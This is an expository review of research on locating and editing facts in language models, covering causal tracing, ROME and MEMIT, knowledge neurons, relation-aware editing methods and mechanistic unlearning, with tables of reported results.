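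Searching only MLP neurons could also miss more in some newer models. In Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the last subject token, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). In Llama-2, choosing the 3,000 neurons from the attention matrices gave less consistent results than choosing them from the MLP layers.

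*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, a follow-up presented at the ICML conference in 2026, finds that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, which makes a fixed cut-off of 3,000 in the ranking hard to justify. The paper also reports that relations remain entangled for reasons other than shared subjects. The signal used to select neurons affects the result too. In the original experiments, neurons chosen by their W_gate outputs had nearly the full effect, while neurons chosen by their W_up outputs had little. Since zeroing either output silences the same hidden unit, the difference must come from which units each signal selects.

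The follow-up also found that the benchmark's relations may not match the model's categories. No set of neurons is strongly tied to the relation between products and companies, but one is tied to the narrower relation between cars and their makers, and removing it has a much clearer effect. Changing how a model names the makers of products might therefore require finding and editing several narrower relations.

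## Tracing single facts, and whether the trace predicts where an edit works

Locate-then-edit methods don't depend on sorting facts into the right categories, since an experimenter can trace each fact separately. In practice, ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen from an average over many traces. If a model stores some facts in other layers, tracing each fact first and editing it at the layer where its trace peaks should work better. Hase and colleagues tested this and found that a fact's trace is nearly useless for choosing the layer to edit.

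### Where the traces of 652 facts peak

They started with about a tenth of CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of facts paired with false alternatives, and kept the 652 facts (32.6%) that GPT-J completed correctly. The test was fairly lenient, since the right answer only had to appear somewhere in the first 36 tokens the model generated.

For each fact, Hase and colleagues traced the MLP outputs through GPT-J's 28 layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token. This gives a curve with one value per layer. In their numbering, which starts at 1, MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9. Many of the curves peak outside this range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

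Some of the spread depends on how many layers the experimenter restores together. With a window of ten, the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. Restoring more layers recovers more of the answer's probability, which favours layer 5 over the layers before it. With narrower windows, many peaks moved from layer 5 towards layer 1, and others from layer 24 towards layer 28. The position of a peak in the first few layers is therefore rather imprecise. Shortened windows don't explain the peaks at layers 16 to 20, which are too far from either end to be affected.

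### Predicting the success of an edit

Next, Hase and colleagues used ROME to replace the true answer to each prompt with a false one. They did this separately at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). Their main measure is the rewrite score, which is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

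For example, an edit that raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.2 to 0.9 achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8 increase, so it scores 87.5%. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the average score was 99%.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of an edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, the correlation should be positive. The negative sign at layer 6 probably doesn't mean much, because the correlation there was −0.006 with the original measures of Meng and colleagues.

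They then combined the layers in a linear regression. Let t(i,l) be the tracing effect of fact i at layer l. The full model predicts the rewrite score as

score(i,l) = m_l + b_l · t(i,l) + error

Each layer has its own constant m_l and its own slope b_l. Two simpler models use only the layer or only the tracing effect. The measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors when always predicting the overall mean)

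which is the share of the variance in edit success that the model explains. The layer alone explained 94.7% and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so once one knows which layer ROME edited, the trace adds 0.1 percentage points.

### When almost every edit succeeds

An obvious objection is that the choice of layer already explains nearly all the variation in edit success, so the trace could add very little. Suppose that two facts score 1.0 and 0.9 when edited at layer 6, and 0.3 and 0.2 when edited at layer 28. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 0.6 add up to 0.50, while those from the two layer means (0.95 and 0.25) add up to only 0.01, so the layer explains 98% of the variance. Even knowing exactly where the model stores each fact could explain at most the remaining 2%.

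The real data are similar. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance must come from that layer. Predictions that didn't take the edited layer into account had a typical error of 0.315, about what you would expect if edits always failed at one layer in eight and always succeeded at the others.

Editing at layer 28 also fails for a simple reason unrelated to storage. No attention head comes after the final layer to copy ROME's change from the subject to the end of the prompt, so the edit can't affect the answer unless the prompt ends with the subject. The 94.7% figure is therefore much less informative than it looks.

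The trace could matter more for two other scores. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt, usually with unrelated text in front. The neighbourhood score covers subjects such as Marseille that share the relation and the old answer. It is 1 if the edit doesn't change the probability of the false answer for these subjects, and 0 if it changes that probability as much as possible. These are the results for ROME, in percent of variance explained.

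| Score | Layer alone | Trace alone | Both | Added by the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 | 0.1 |
| Paraphrase | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 | 2.4 |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the three | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 | 0.9 |

For paraphrases, the layer leaves 72% of the variance unexplained, and the trace accounts for only 2.4 percentage points of that. So the objection is correct for the rewrite score, but the conclusion still holds. Even this small contribution may not help an editor, because at most layers facts with larger tracing effects had somewhat lower average scores.

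Something else, perhaps the wording, the subject or the relation, must determine whether an edit carries over to rewordings and leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. Hase and colleagues did not include the relation as a predictor, which would have taken little extra work and shown whether some relations are easier to edit than others.

The best layer to edit also depends on the goal of the edit. As a further check, they had the unedited model write short texts about each subject from prompts like "Paris is a", then measured how well the edited model still predicted those texts. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, whereas the other scores mostly showed the opposite trend.

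Perhaps the model spreads most facts over so many layers that an edit to any layer affects part of the fact. The researchers tested this on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three other layers reached half the maximum effect. The trace added 0.2 points for these facts. Results were also similar with GPT-2 XL, with a dataset of questions instead of incomplete sentences, and when facts were located by setting internal vectors to zero instead of restoring them.

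### An edit that resembles a trace

Causal tracing and ROME differ in two ways that could hide a connection between tracing results and editing success. Tracing raises the probability of the true answer on a prompt with a noisy subject, while ROME raises the probability of a false answer on a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore defined four more editing problems that move away from ordinary editing step by step. They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning that limit how far the weights may move, one for a single layer and one for five adjacent layers. The last column of the table gives the most that the trace added to the explained variance of the rewrite score with any of the four methods, in percentage points.

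| Problem | Subject | Goal of the edit | Added by the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | clean | raise a false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | clean | raise the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | clean | lower the true answer | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | clean | raise the true answer | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | noisy | raise the true answer | 3.2 |

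Fact Forcing is the variant closest to tracing. The experimenter adds noise to the vector of "Paris" and changes the weights until the model answers "France" despite the noise. This edit has no practical use, but if traces predict where any kind of edit works, they should predict it for this one.

Traces did predict edit success in Fact Forcing, though only slightly and mainly with fine-tuning. When fine-tuning changed five layers, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance in edit success, and adding the trace raised this to 66.6%. With ROME, the trace added only 0.3 percentage points. The other variants changed the target or lowered a probability instead of raising it, which made little difference, so Hase and colleagues attribute the connection to the noisy subject. Even for Fact Forcing, they found it better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

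For Fact Erasure, the trace added at most 0.3 points in an experiment with the 489 facts that had enough initial probability to erase. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because deleting a fact seems to require knowing where it is far more than adding a new one does. Matching the five edited layers exactly to the five restored layers didn't strengthen the connection between the trace and edit success either.

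### Different relations or different wordings

Hase and colleagues pool the traces of all relations. The peak layers could therefore vary between relations, within each relation, or both, and only the first would support the search for a relation mechanism. The total variance of the peak layers is the variance between the relations' averages plus the average variance within relations. In the two invented cases below, the same six peak layers belong to different facts.

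| | Location facts | Language facts | Variance between relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 5, 6, 7 | 17, 18, 19 | 98% |
| Second case | 5, 7, 18 | 6, 17, 19 | 11% |

A chart of all six peaks would look the same in both cases. In the first, an editor could use one layer for location facts and another for language facts. In the second, knowing the relation would help little in choosing a layer. Even the first case wouldn't establish that the model has a mechanism for each relation, because tracing adds noise only to the subject. It would show that information about different subjects takes a similar route through the model when the question is the same.

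The traced layer can also change with the prompt's wording, which further complicates the comparison. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool for inspecting edits and uses it to trace a few facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The trace pointed to layer 16 for a prompt placing the Eiffel Tower "in the middle of" Paris, layer 12 for one asking for the city where the tower can be found, and layer 20 for one describing it as the most iconic structure in the city. For the Space Needle, the traced layer was 18 with one wording and 14 with two others.

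Benz and colleagues make clear that these are case studies, and the wordings aren't perfectly equivalent. Still, a shift of eight layers for one fact is large compared with the six layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J. If such shifts are common, some of the spread among the 652 facts may come from their prompts rather than from where the model stores them. To separate the effects of relation, subject and wording, a study would need several subjects for each relation and several wordings for each subject.

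Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, studied wording on a larger scale, with neurons instead of layers. They took facts from ParaRel, a dataset that expresses each relation in several ways, and used three existing methods to find the "knowledge neurons" for every wording. If a model stores a fact in a few fixed neurons, all wordings should lead to the same ones. Their consistency score is

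CS = (number of neurons found for more than one wording) / (number of neurons found for any wording)

Suppose three wordings lead to the neuron sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Two of the six neurons appear in more than one set, so the score is 0.33. This score is lenient, since a stricter one that counted only neurons in all three sets would be 0.

They classified facts with a low score as inconsistent. With a fixed threshold for each model, all three methods agreed on this label for 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B. A threshold derived from the data gave 53%, 70% and 70%. The shares therefore depend on the threshold, and it isn't clear that Llama-3 is less consistent than Llama-2.

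Facts in the "consistent" group had average scores between 0.14 and 0.30, so even there most of the neurons appeared for only one wording. In the inconsistent group, the averages were between 0.03 and 0.07. Chen and colleagues report that the two groups differ significantly, but this is unsurprising because they formed the groups by splitting the same score.

The instability appears across a range of relations, not just a few unusual ones. With neurons from one of the three methods and an example threshold of 0.3, most facts in these relations score below the threshold. The scores compare rewordings of single facts, so they don't show whether Paris and Marseille share neurons when both prompts have the same wording.

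A possible explanation is that the methods for finding neurons are unreliable. Chen and colleagues test this by removing the neurons and checking what the model still answers. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B after they zeroed the neurons' weights. The first two scores measure successful erasure, and the third measures how well the model kept its unrelated answers. The last column gives the increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text.

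| Facts | Neurons removed | Same prompt | Rewordings | Unrelated prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | +4% |
| Inconsistent | for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | +5% |
| Consistent | for all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | +18% |
| Inconsistent | for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +105% |

For inconsistent facts, removing the neurons for one wording erased the answer to that wording about as often as for consistent facts, but almost never affected the other wordings. GPT-2 showed the same pattern (0.47 for rewordings of consistent facts, 0.09 for inconsistent ones). This supports the view that the neurons differ from wording to wording. Removing the neurons for all wordings did erase the answer across wordings, but it severely damaged the model. Some of that damage is expected, because wordings that share few neurons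 produce a larger set to remove.

Success scores were low, at about a third even on the original prompt, so the neurons may be a small and variable part of what produces the answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons correspond to a query rather than a fact, and that attention selects the ones that fit the query. The larger sets of relation neurons in Llama-2 seem more stable, since removing neurons found with English prompts also lowered accuracy in other languages. A model may handle a relation in a fairly stable way while the neurons for each fact vary with the phrasing.

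### Locating a rule of grammar with the same method

A small set of neurons may also have little to do with facts in particular. Earlier work on knowledge neurons had argued that two to five MLP neurons are enough to locate a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. The search gives each neuron an attribution score for a prompt:

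α = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(γw̄) dγ

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the right word changes with the neuron's activation. The integral runs from zero to w̄, so the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much switching off this neuron would lower the probability of the right word.

The search then keeps neurons that reach at least 20% of the highest score in a minimum share of the prompts. This minimum starts at 70% and moves up or down in steps of five percentage points until between two and five neurons remain, so the small number of neurons is partly a result of the procedure. Niu and colleagues also compared how similar the scores are across prompts, which avoids these thresholds.

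They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a word like "that" or "those" agrees with the noun after it. In BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, "this" and "that" shared a high-scoring neuron in layer 10, and "these" and "those" shared another in layer 9. The method therefore locates grammatical number in two neurons, as narrowly as it locates facts. Suppressing these neurons changed the words' probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model preferred.

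Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use, some of which people can interpret, rather than knowledge. Whether or not one accepts that distinction, finding a compact location this way isn't specific evidence for a memory of facts. The grammar result is still mildly encouraging for relations. The two neurons matter for many different nouns, so a very small set of neurons can at least contribute to a general rule. But grammatical number has only two values, so it is a much simpler case than the capitals of the world.

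### Editing randomly chosen heads

Even if an edit works at the plausible location a method finds, an edit elsewhere might have worked equally well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example where the evidence for a location looks very good at first. The example concerns truthfulness rather than individual facts in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model with 1,024 attention heads.

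They first repeated an earlier experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For every head, they trained a probe on the head's output to predict whether the model had just read a true or a false answer. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added to each head's output a vector pointing from its average for false answers to its average for true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful, and they remained informative. They then tried the same procedure on 16 random sets of 16 heads. It was clearly less effective there (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) and often made no noticeable difference.

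The random heads may have done worse only because the vectors added to them were poor. A head whose output hardly distinguishes true from false answers also gives a noisy average difference, so the test partly measures the same thing as the probe. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the 16 selected heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer true answers over false ones, with changes that could affect only the chosen heads. If r is the residual stream after a layer without the edit, the edited version is

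r + ⟨a, o⟩ · Σ_h W_h b_h

The vector o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and W_h is the output matrix of head h. Training sets a and b, but b_h is fixed at zero for every head outside the chosen group. The product ⟨a, o⟩ controls how strongly the edit acts in a given context, and the sum determines what it adds. For comparison, they tuned the attention output matrices throughout the model without restricting the heads.

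With this method, editing the 16 selected heads was about as effective as the unrestricted tuning. Many edits at the random heads, which had seemed useless before, worked about as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the unrestricted tuning on their own. None of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could each do this, though the margin of error is wide because only 24 were tested.

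The single-head result is slightly weaker than it sounds. The edit writes through one head, but its strength depends on a, which can draw on every head in the layer. Nineteen of the 24 heads also fell short, so location matters somewhat. The probe-selected heads had a small advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of letting the model write its own. Truthfulness may also be an unusually easy target, since a general shift towards cautious answers could improve the score, whereas making the model place Paris in Italy while keeping Marseille in France requires an edit that responds to one subject.

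None of this justifies the original inference, because it relied only on the edit succeeding at the selected heads, and the edit would have succeeded at the random heads too.

### What a successful edit can prove

An edit to a component can change the model's answer from "France" to "Italy" even if "France" didn't come from that component. The edit's success shows only that a change there can reach the output and outweigh the rest of the network. Since the layers add their outputs to a common stream, a strong enough change almost anywhere can determine the answer. Suppose the MLP in layer 18 gives "France" a lead of 3 logits over "Italy". An edit to layer 6 that adds 5 to the logit for "Italy" changes the answer even if layer 6 contributed nothing to the original one.

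Benz and colleagues observed what looks like such an override in GPT-2 XL. After the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", they decoded the residual stream at each layer into its most likely next tokens. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa was "Cape" in eighth place at layer 39, and "South" took first place at layer 42. They used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. "Germany" was then already in first place at layer 24, 15 layers before the unedited model showed any sign of the original answer. Editing layer 7, where the causal trace of this fact peaked, gave similar results. In this one example, the edited model clearly doesn't produce the new answer the way the unedited model produced the old one.

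Hase and colleagues suggest a general explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the layer at which information enters the stream should matter. They leave this difficulty unresolved. Part of the answer may be that ROME optimises the new value for the particular layer it edits, so the value is already adjusted to the later layers, whereas swapped layers have had no such adjustment.

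A failed edit can also mislead. Editing the random heads in Alpaca failed at first because the edits were poor, and ROME fails in the last layer of GPT-J because no path leads from there to the answer. Neither failure is evidence about what the model stores in those places.

An edit is much better evidence when the experimenter compares it with the best edits of the same size at other locations. If one component clearly outperforms the alternatives, it is a special place to intervene, though it may not be the source of the original answer. To show that the model normally relies on the component, the experimenter would have to remove it and see the answer disappear, but the answer may survive because other components can take over. Wang and Veitch's strictest standard is to show that a location is unique, or at least necessary. A developer who wants to monitor a behaviour by watching a few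 components would need to meet this standard, because otherwise changes elsewhere could alter the behaviour without affecting those components.

To test whether a head governs a whole relation, the comparison would have to include many subjects. If a head governs "is located in", a single change to it should affect Paris, Marseille and Milan in the way the editor predicted, and equally good edits at random heads should not. A successful edit to Paris alone shows only that the head has some path to the output.

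### What tracing is still good for

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, which is a different question from where a change to the weights works best. They therefore don't regard their result as a refutation of causal tracing.

This seems right, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses a trace to justify an edit. Tracing does seem to have been a useful guide for choosing which token to edit. The ROME paper used traces to choose the last token of the subject, and on average ROME works better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues add that the evidence would be stronger if someone tested the choice of token fact by fact, as they did for layers.

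Average traces in newer models point to the same general region. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and two diffusion models from 2025, LLaDA and Dream. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and each position can use the text on both sides of it. In all four models, restoring MLP outputs in early-to-middle layers at the last subject token recovered much of the answer's probability. A second site, at the answer's position in the upper layers, depended mainly on attention. The MLP effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts on which the paired models were equally confident. Qwen and Dream also showed a smaller contribution from attention in early layers.

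Park and Jo then edited 500 facts at once with MEMIT at different tokens and in different ranges of layers. In the diffusion models, the last subject token was again the best position, and early-to-middle layers were the best range. This range only partly overlapped with the peak of the traces, so they chose the layers for each model by testing edits directly. Because the traces are averages, they support the choice of a region but do not affect the finding about individual facts.

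The same experiments also show that a shared location does not guarantee that edits work equally well in every model. For one-token answers, edits succeeded in at least 92% of cases in all four models. For four-token answers, success was 89% in Llama-3 and 95% in Qwen2.5, but only 27% in LLaDA and 34% in Dream. MEMIT had computed the new value with the whole answer blank, whereas a diffusion model also passes through states in which part of the answer is filled in. When Park and Jo included such states in the calculation, success rose to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream, although they edited the same layers.

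## Edits designed around the relation

ROME's key contains almost no information about the relation, so its edits can also change other facts about the same subject. Several groups have therefore designed edits that account for the relation or for how a model looks up facts. Most of these edits improve on ROME in at least one respect, but no group has identified a component that serves only one relation.

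### Measuring over-generalisation

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Chinese". The edited model then output Shanghai Shenhua as Messi's club instead of FC Barcelona.

To measure how often this happens, they added other facts about each edited subject to CounterFact, choosing only facts that the unedited model answered correctly. An edit passes on one of these facts if the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new object. They call the share of passes relation specificity. It is 100% before editing because of how they chose the facts, and it fell after a ROME edit to 41.1% in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama-2-7B.

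These figures may still understate the problem. For Messi's club, the test checks only whether "FC Barcelona" is more probable than "Chinese", so a model that wrongly answers "Shanghai Shenhua" could still pass.

### Moving the edit to the relation words

Liu and colleagues looked for a better place to edit by repeating causal tracing with the noise on the relation words instead of the subject. Restoring MLP outputs helped mainly at the last relation token, where the average recovery was 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. However, that token is also the last in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so a peak there is not very surprising.

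They also decoded the residual stream at this token into its 50 most likely next tokens. The share of these tokens that fitted the relation rose until layer 36 of GPT-2 XL's 48 and then levelled off. Blocking the MLP layers reduced this share much more than blocking attention did. This resembles what Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, where relation heads and late MLP layers raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

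Their editing method, RETS, changes the MLP in layer 36 and takes its key from the last relation token. In "Paris is located in", attention has brought in information about Paris by that token, so the key depends on both the subject and the relation. But "Marseille is located in" ends in the same words, and the keys for the two prompts are much more similar than keys taken at the city names. An edit to Paris is therefore more likely to affect Marseille.

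RETS tries to prevent this with an extra term. Let the columns of K_r be the keys of several prompts with other subjects, and the columns of V_r their current outputs. RETS minimises

‖ŴK − V‖² + ‖ŴK_r − V_r‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The derivation is the same as for ROME, with C replaced by C + K_rK_rᵀ. The update therefore points less along the directions that the edited prompt shares with the other prompts.

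A small example with invented keys shows the drawback. Each key has five coordinates, for location, language, Paris, Marseille and Madrid. The relation's coordinate is 1 and the subject's is 0.5, so the key for the location of Paris is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0). C is the identity matrix, and the extra term contains nine copies of Madrid's location key. The table gives the share of the full change that reaches each prompt.

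| Prompt | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, location (edited) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marseille, location | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Madrid, location | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Paris, language | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The term protects Madrid and, to a lesser degree, Marseille, which it doesn't include. But it does so by making the update rely more on the Paris coordinate, which increases the leak to the city's language.

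The results on CounterFact follow the same pattern. All values are percentages, and "other subjects" refers to neighbours such as Marseille.

| Model and method | New answer | Rewordings | Other subjects | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.2 | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS without the extra term | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
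| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 13.7 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| RETS without the extra term | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |

RETS protects the subject's other relations much better than ROME, but its edits carry over to fewer rewordings and do more damage to other subjects. Its average over the four scores is slightly higher than ROME's in GPT-2 XL (79.7 against 78.4) and slightly lower in GPT-J (80.7 against 81.7). The extra term also lowers the fluency score of the model's text, from 626 to 577 in GPT-2 XL.

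An editing method can score well on other relations without relying on knowledge of how the model processes relations. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much the weights can change, scored higher than RETS on this measure in GPT-J. It did so partly by making narrow edits, fewer than half of which carried over to rewordings.

Liu and colleagues use the same layer for every relation, so RETS provides a better place to edit single facts but does not isolate a relation mechanism. Perhaps the most interesting result for whole-relation editing is that, without the extra term, one edit in GPT-J made the false answer more likely than the right one for most neighbouring subjects. This suggests that the keys at this point consist largely of something those subjects share. An editor who wanted to change the whole relation could try to use this spillover deliberately, but Liu and colleagues only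 try to suppress it.

### Learning the address

RETS accepts whatever keys the model provides. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, train the address separately from the change that the edit writes. For an MLP matrix W with input h, the edited layer returns

Wh + Σᵢ uᵢ gᵢ(h), where gᵢ(h) = φ(αᵢ(vᵢ · h/‖h‖ − τᵢ))

For edit i, uᵢ is the change to write, vᵢ is the address and gᵢ is a gate between 0 and 1. φ is a sigmoid that sets values below 0.001 to zero. In ROME, a prompt with an overlap of 0.8 receives 80% of the change. With an invented threshold τ = 0.9 and α = 100, the same overlap gives φ(−10), which is zero, while full overlap gives φ(10), which is almost 1.

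The training data for each address includes rewordings of the edited prompt, which should open the gate, and prompts about unrelated facts, which should leave it closed. It also includes prompts with the same subject but a different relation, which are the hardest to exclude. One learned linear map turns the hidden states of incoming prompts into codes, and another does the same for the edits. The dot product of a prompt's code and an edit's code is high when the prompt falls within the edit's scope.

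Li and colleagues tested the addresses on 632 CounterFact facts from 34 relations, with subjects not seen in training. For each prompt, the method had to pick out the right edit among 16 alternatives with the same subject but the wrong relation. It succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 31% using the raw hidden states and about 6% by chance. A linear map can therefore recover the relation from these states fairly reliably, even for new subjects, though the model may not use this information.

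They then made between 839 and 1,301 edits at once in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using three sets of facts. The new answers appeared for 95.5% to 99.9% of the original prompts, and at least 98.1% of answers to out-of-scope prompts stayed the same. But the new answers appeared for only 22% to 47% of reworded prompts. AlphaEdit, the strongest competitor overall, reached 80% to 90% on reworded prompts in Llama-3.1-8B but kept only 33% to 58% of the out-of-scope answers.

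The gates explain most of the failures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gate value was 0.860 for original prompts but 0.057 for rewordings, so most rewordings never trigger the edit. The gates protect the subject's other relations partly by being so narrow that they also exclude many valid questions about the edited relation.

In one comparison, Li and colleagues left the subject out of the text from which they computed the keys. The 632 edits then shared only 179 addresses, which made it harder to select the right change for each fact. An editor for a whole relation, however, would need an address that ignores the subject, though they didn't try to use one that way. ALOE learns its addresses from labelled prompts rather than finding a component that the model already uses for the relation, so it too is a method for single facts.

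### Editing the relation instead of the object

An editor can also change the relation in a fact triple. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) introduced RaKE, a benchmark of 21,919 edits, some to an entity and others to the relation. The paper treats the two as different perspectives on the same knowledge, because changing any part of a triple changes the fact.

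In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (2024), Wei, Yu and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of edit have the same result. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J from one side, then tested the edited knowledge from both. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the edit.

| Model and method | Relation edited: entity answers | Relation edited: relation answers | Entity edited: entity answers | Entity edited: relation answers |
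|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 24.2 | 91.4 | 93.9 | 97.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 31.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 18.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Relation edits rarely change the entity answers, but most entity edits also change the relation answers, though accuracy on rewordings was only 74% to 76% in that direction. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models represent relations and entities separately.

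The asymmetry is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The two edits needn't be logically equivalent. Changing the relation between Paris and France from "is located in" to "borders" doesn't specify a new location for Paris, so a model that still gives the old location hasn't necessarily failed. The published scores also lack an unedited baseline, so it's hard to tell how much each edit changed. With MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, entity edits even scored higher on the relation side than relation edits did (97.3% against 91.4%), so the relation questions may be easier.

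Wei and colleagues also added noise to the relation words and traced 1,207 statements. They found strong effects in higher MLP layers and in middle-to-upper attention layers, and argue that tracing from the subject alone is incomplete. This agrees only partly with the RETS experiments, in which MLP layers mattered much more than attention. Both studies average their traces over many relations, so the results can't show whether "is located in" and "has as its official language" depend on different components. Wei and colleagues consider it unreasonable to use this kind of localisation to choose which weights to edit.

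### Editing the layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that localisation can help an editor. It divides recall into a lookup stage, in which MLP layers add facts to the subject's vector, and an extraction stage, in which later components turn one of those facts into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the output, so they tend to favour those in the extraction stage. Changing these components might suppress an answer in one prompt format but leave the fact available in another.

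They tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, partly with facts about 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the athlete's sport from the residual stream and looked for the layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, close to the layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J.

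The facts in CounterFact have too many possible answers for such probes, so the researchers first identified the heads and MLP layers that directly raise the right answer's score relative to a wrong one's. They then looked for MLP layers that strongly affect the answer through those components, and treated these as the lookup layers.

The edits themselves were ordinary fine-tuning, restricted to the selected components. The training loss was

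L = λ₁L_new + λ₂L_keep + λ₃L_text

The first term rewards the new answers, the second preserves the remaining facts, and the third preserves performance on general text. Most of the alternatives, including causal tracing and a random selection, had the same number of trainable parameters as the lookup layers.

In one experiment, they trained the models to forget the sport of every basketball player, then asked them the same questions in multiple-choice form. In the two columns about basketball players, a lower score means better forgetting.

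| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |

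The problem is clearest with attribution patching, a fast approximation of causal tracing. After the components it selected were trained, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still chose it in 77% of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers worked far better, but it beat training the whole model by only about nine percentage points.

The advantage was larger when Guo and colleagues assigned a false sport to 16 or 64 athletes than when they made the model forget a whole group. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy was more than 40 points above the alternatives. On CounterFact, lookup edits also did best on multiple choice. They did best on rewordings too, except in a series of sequential edits, where editing randomly selected components worked better.

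In the relearning test, they retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. If the edit had removed the facts, retraining on the first half shouldn't restore the sports of the second. After edits based on causal tracing, the models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

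The relearning result is better evidence for avoiding the traced components than for choosing the lookup layers. Training the whole model, all MLP layers or random components gave competitive results on the same test. On CounterFact, recovery was at most 7% for every method, so the test barely distinguished between them.

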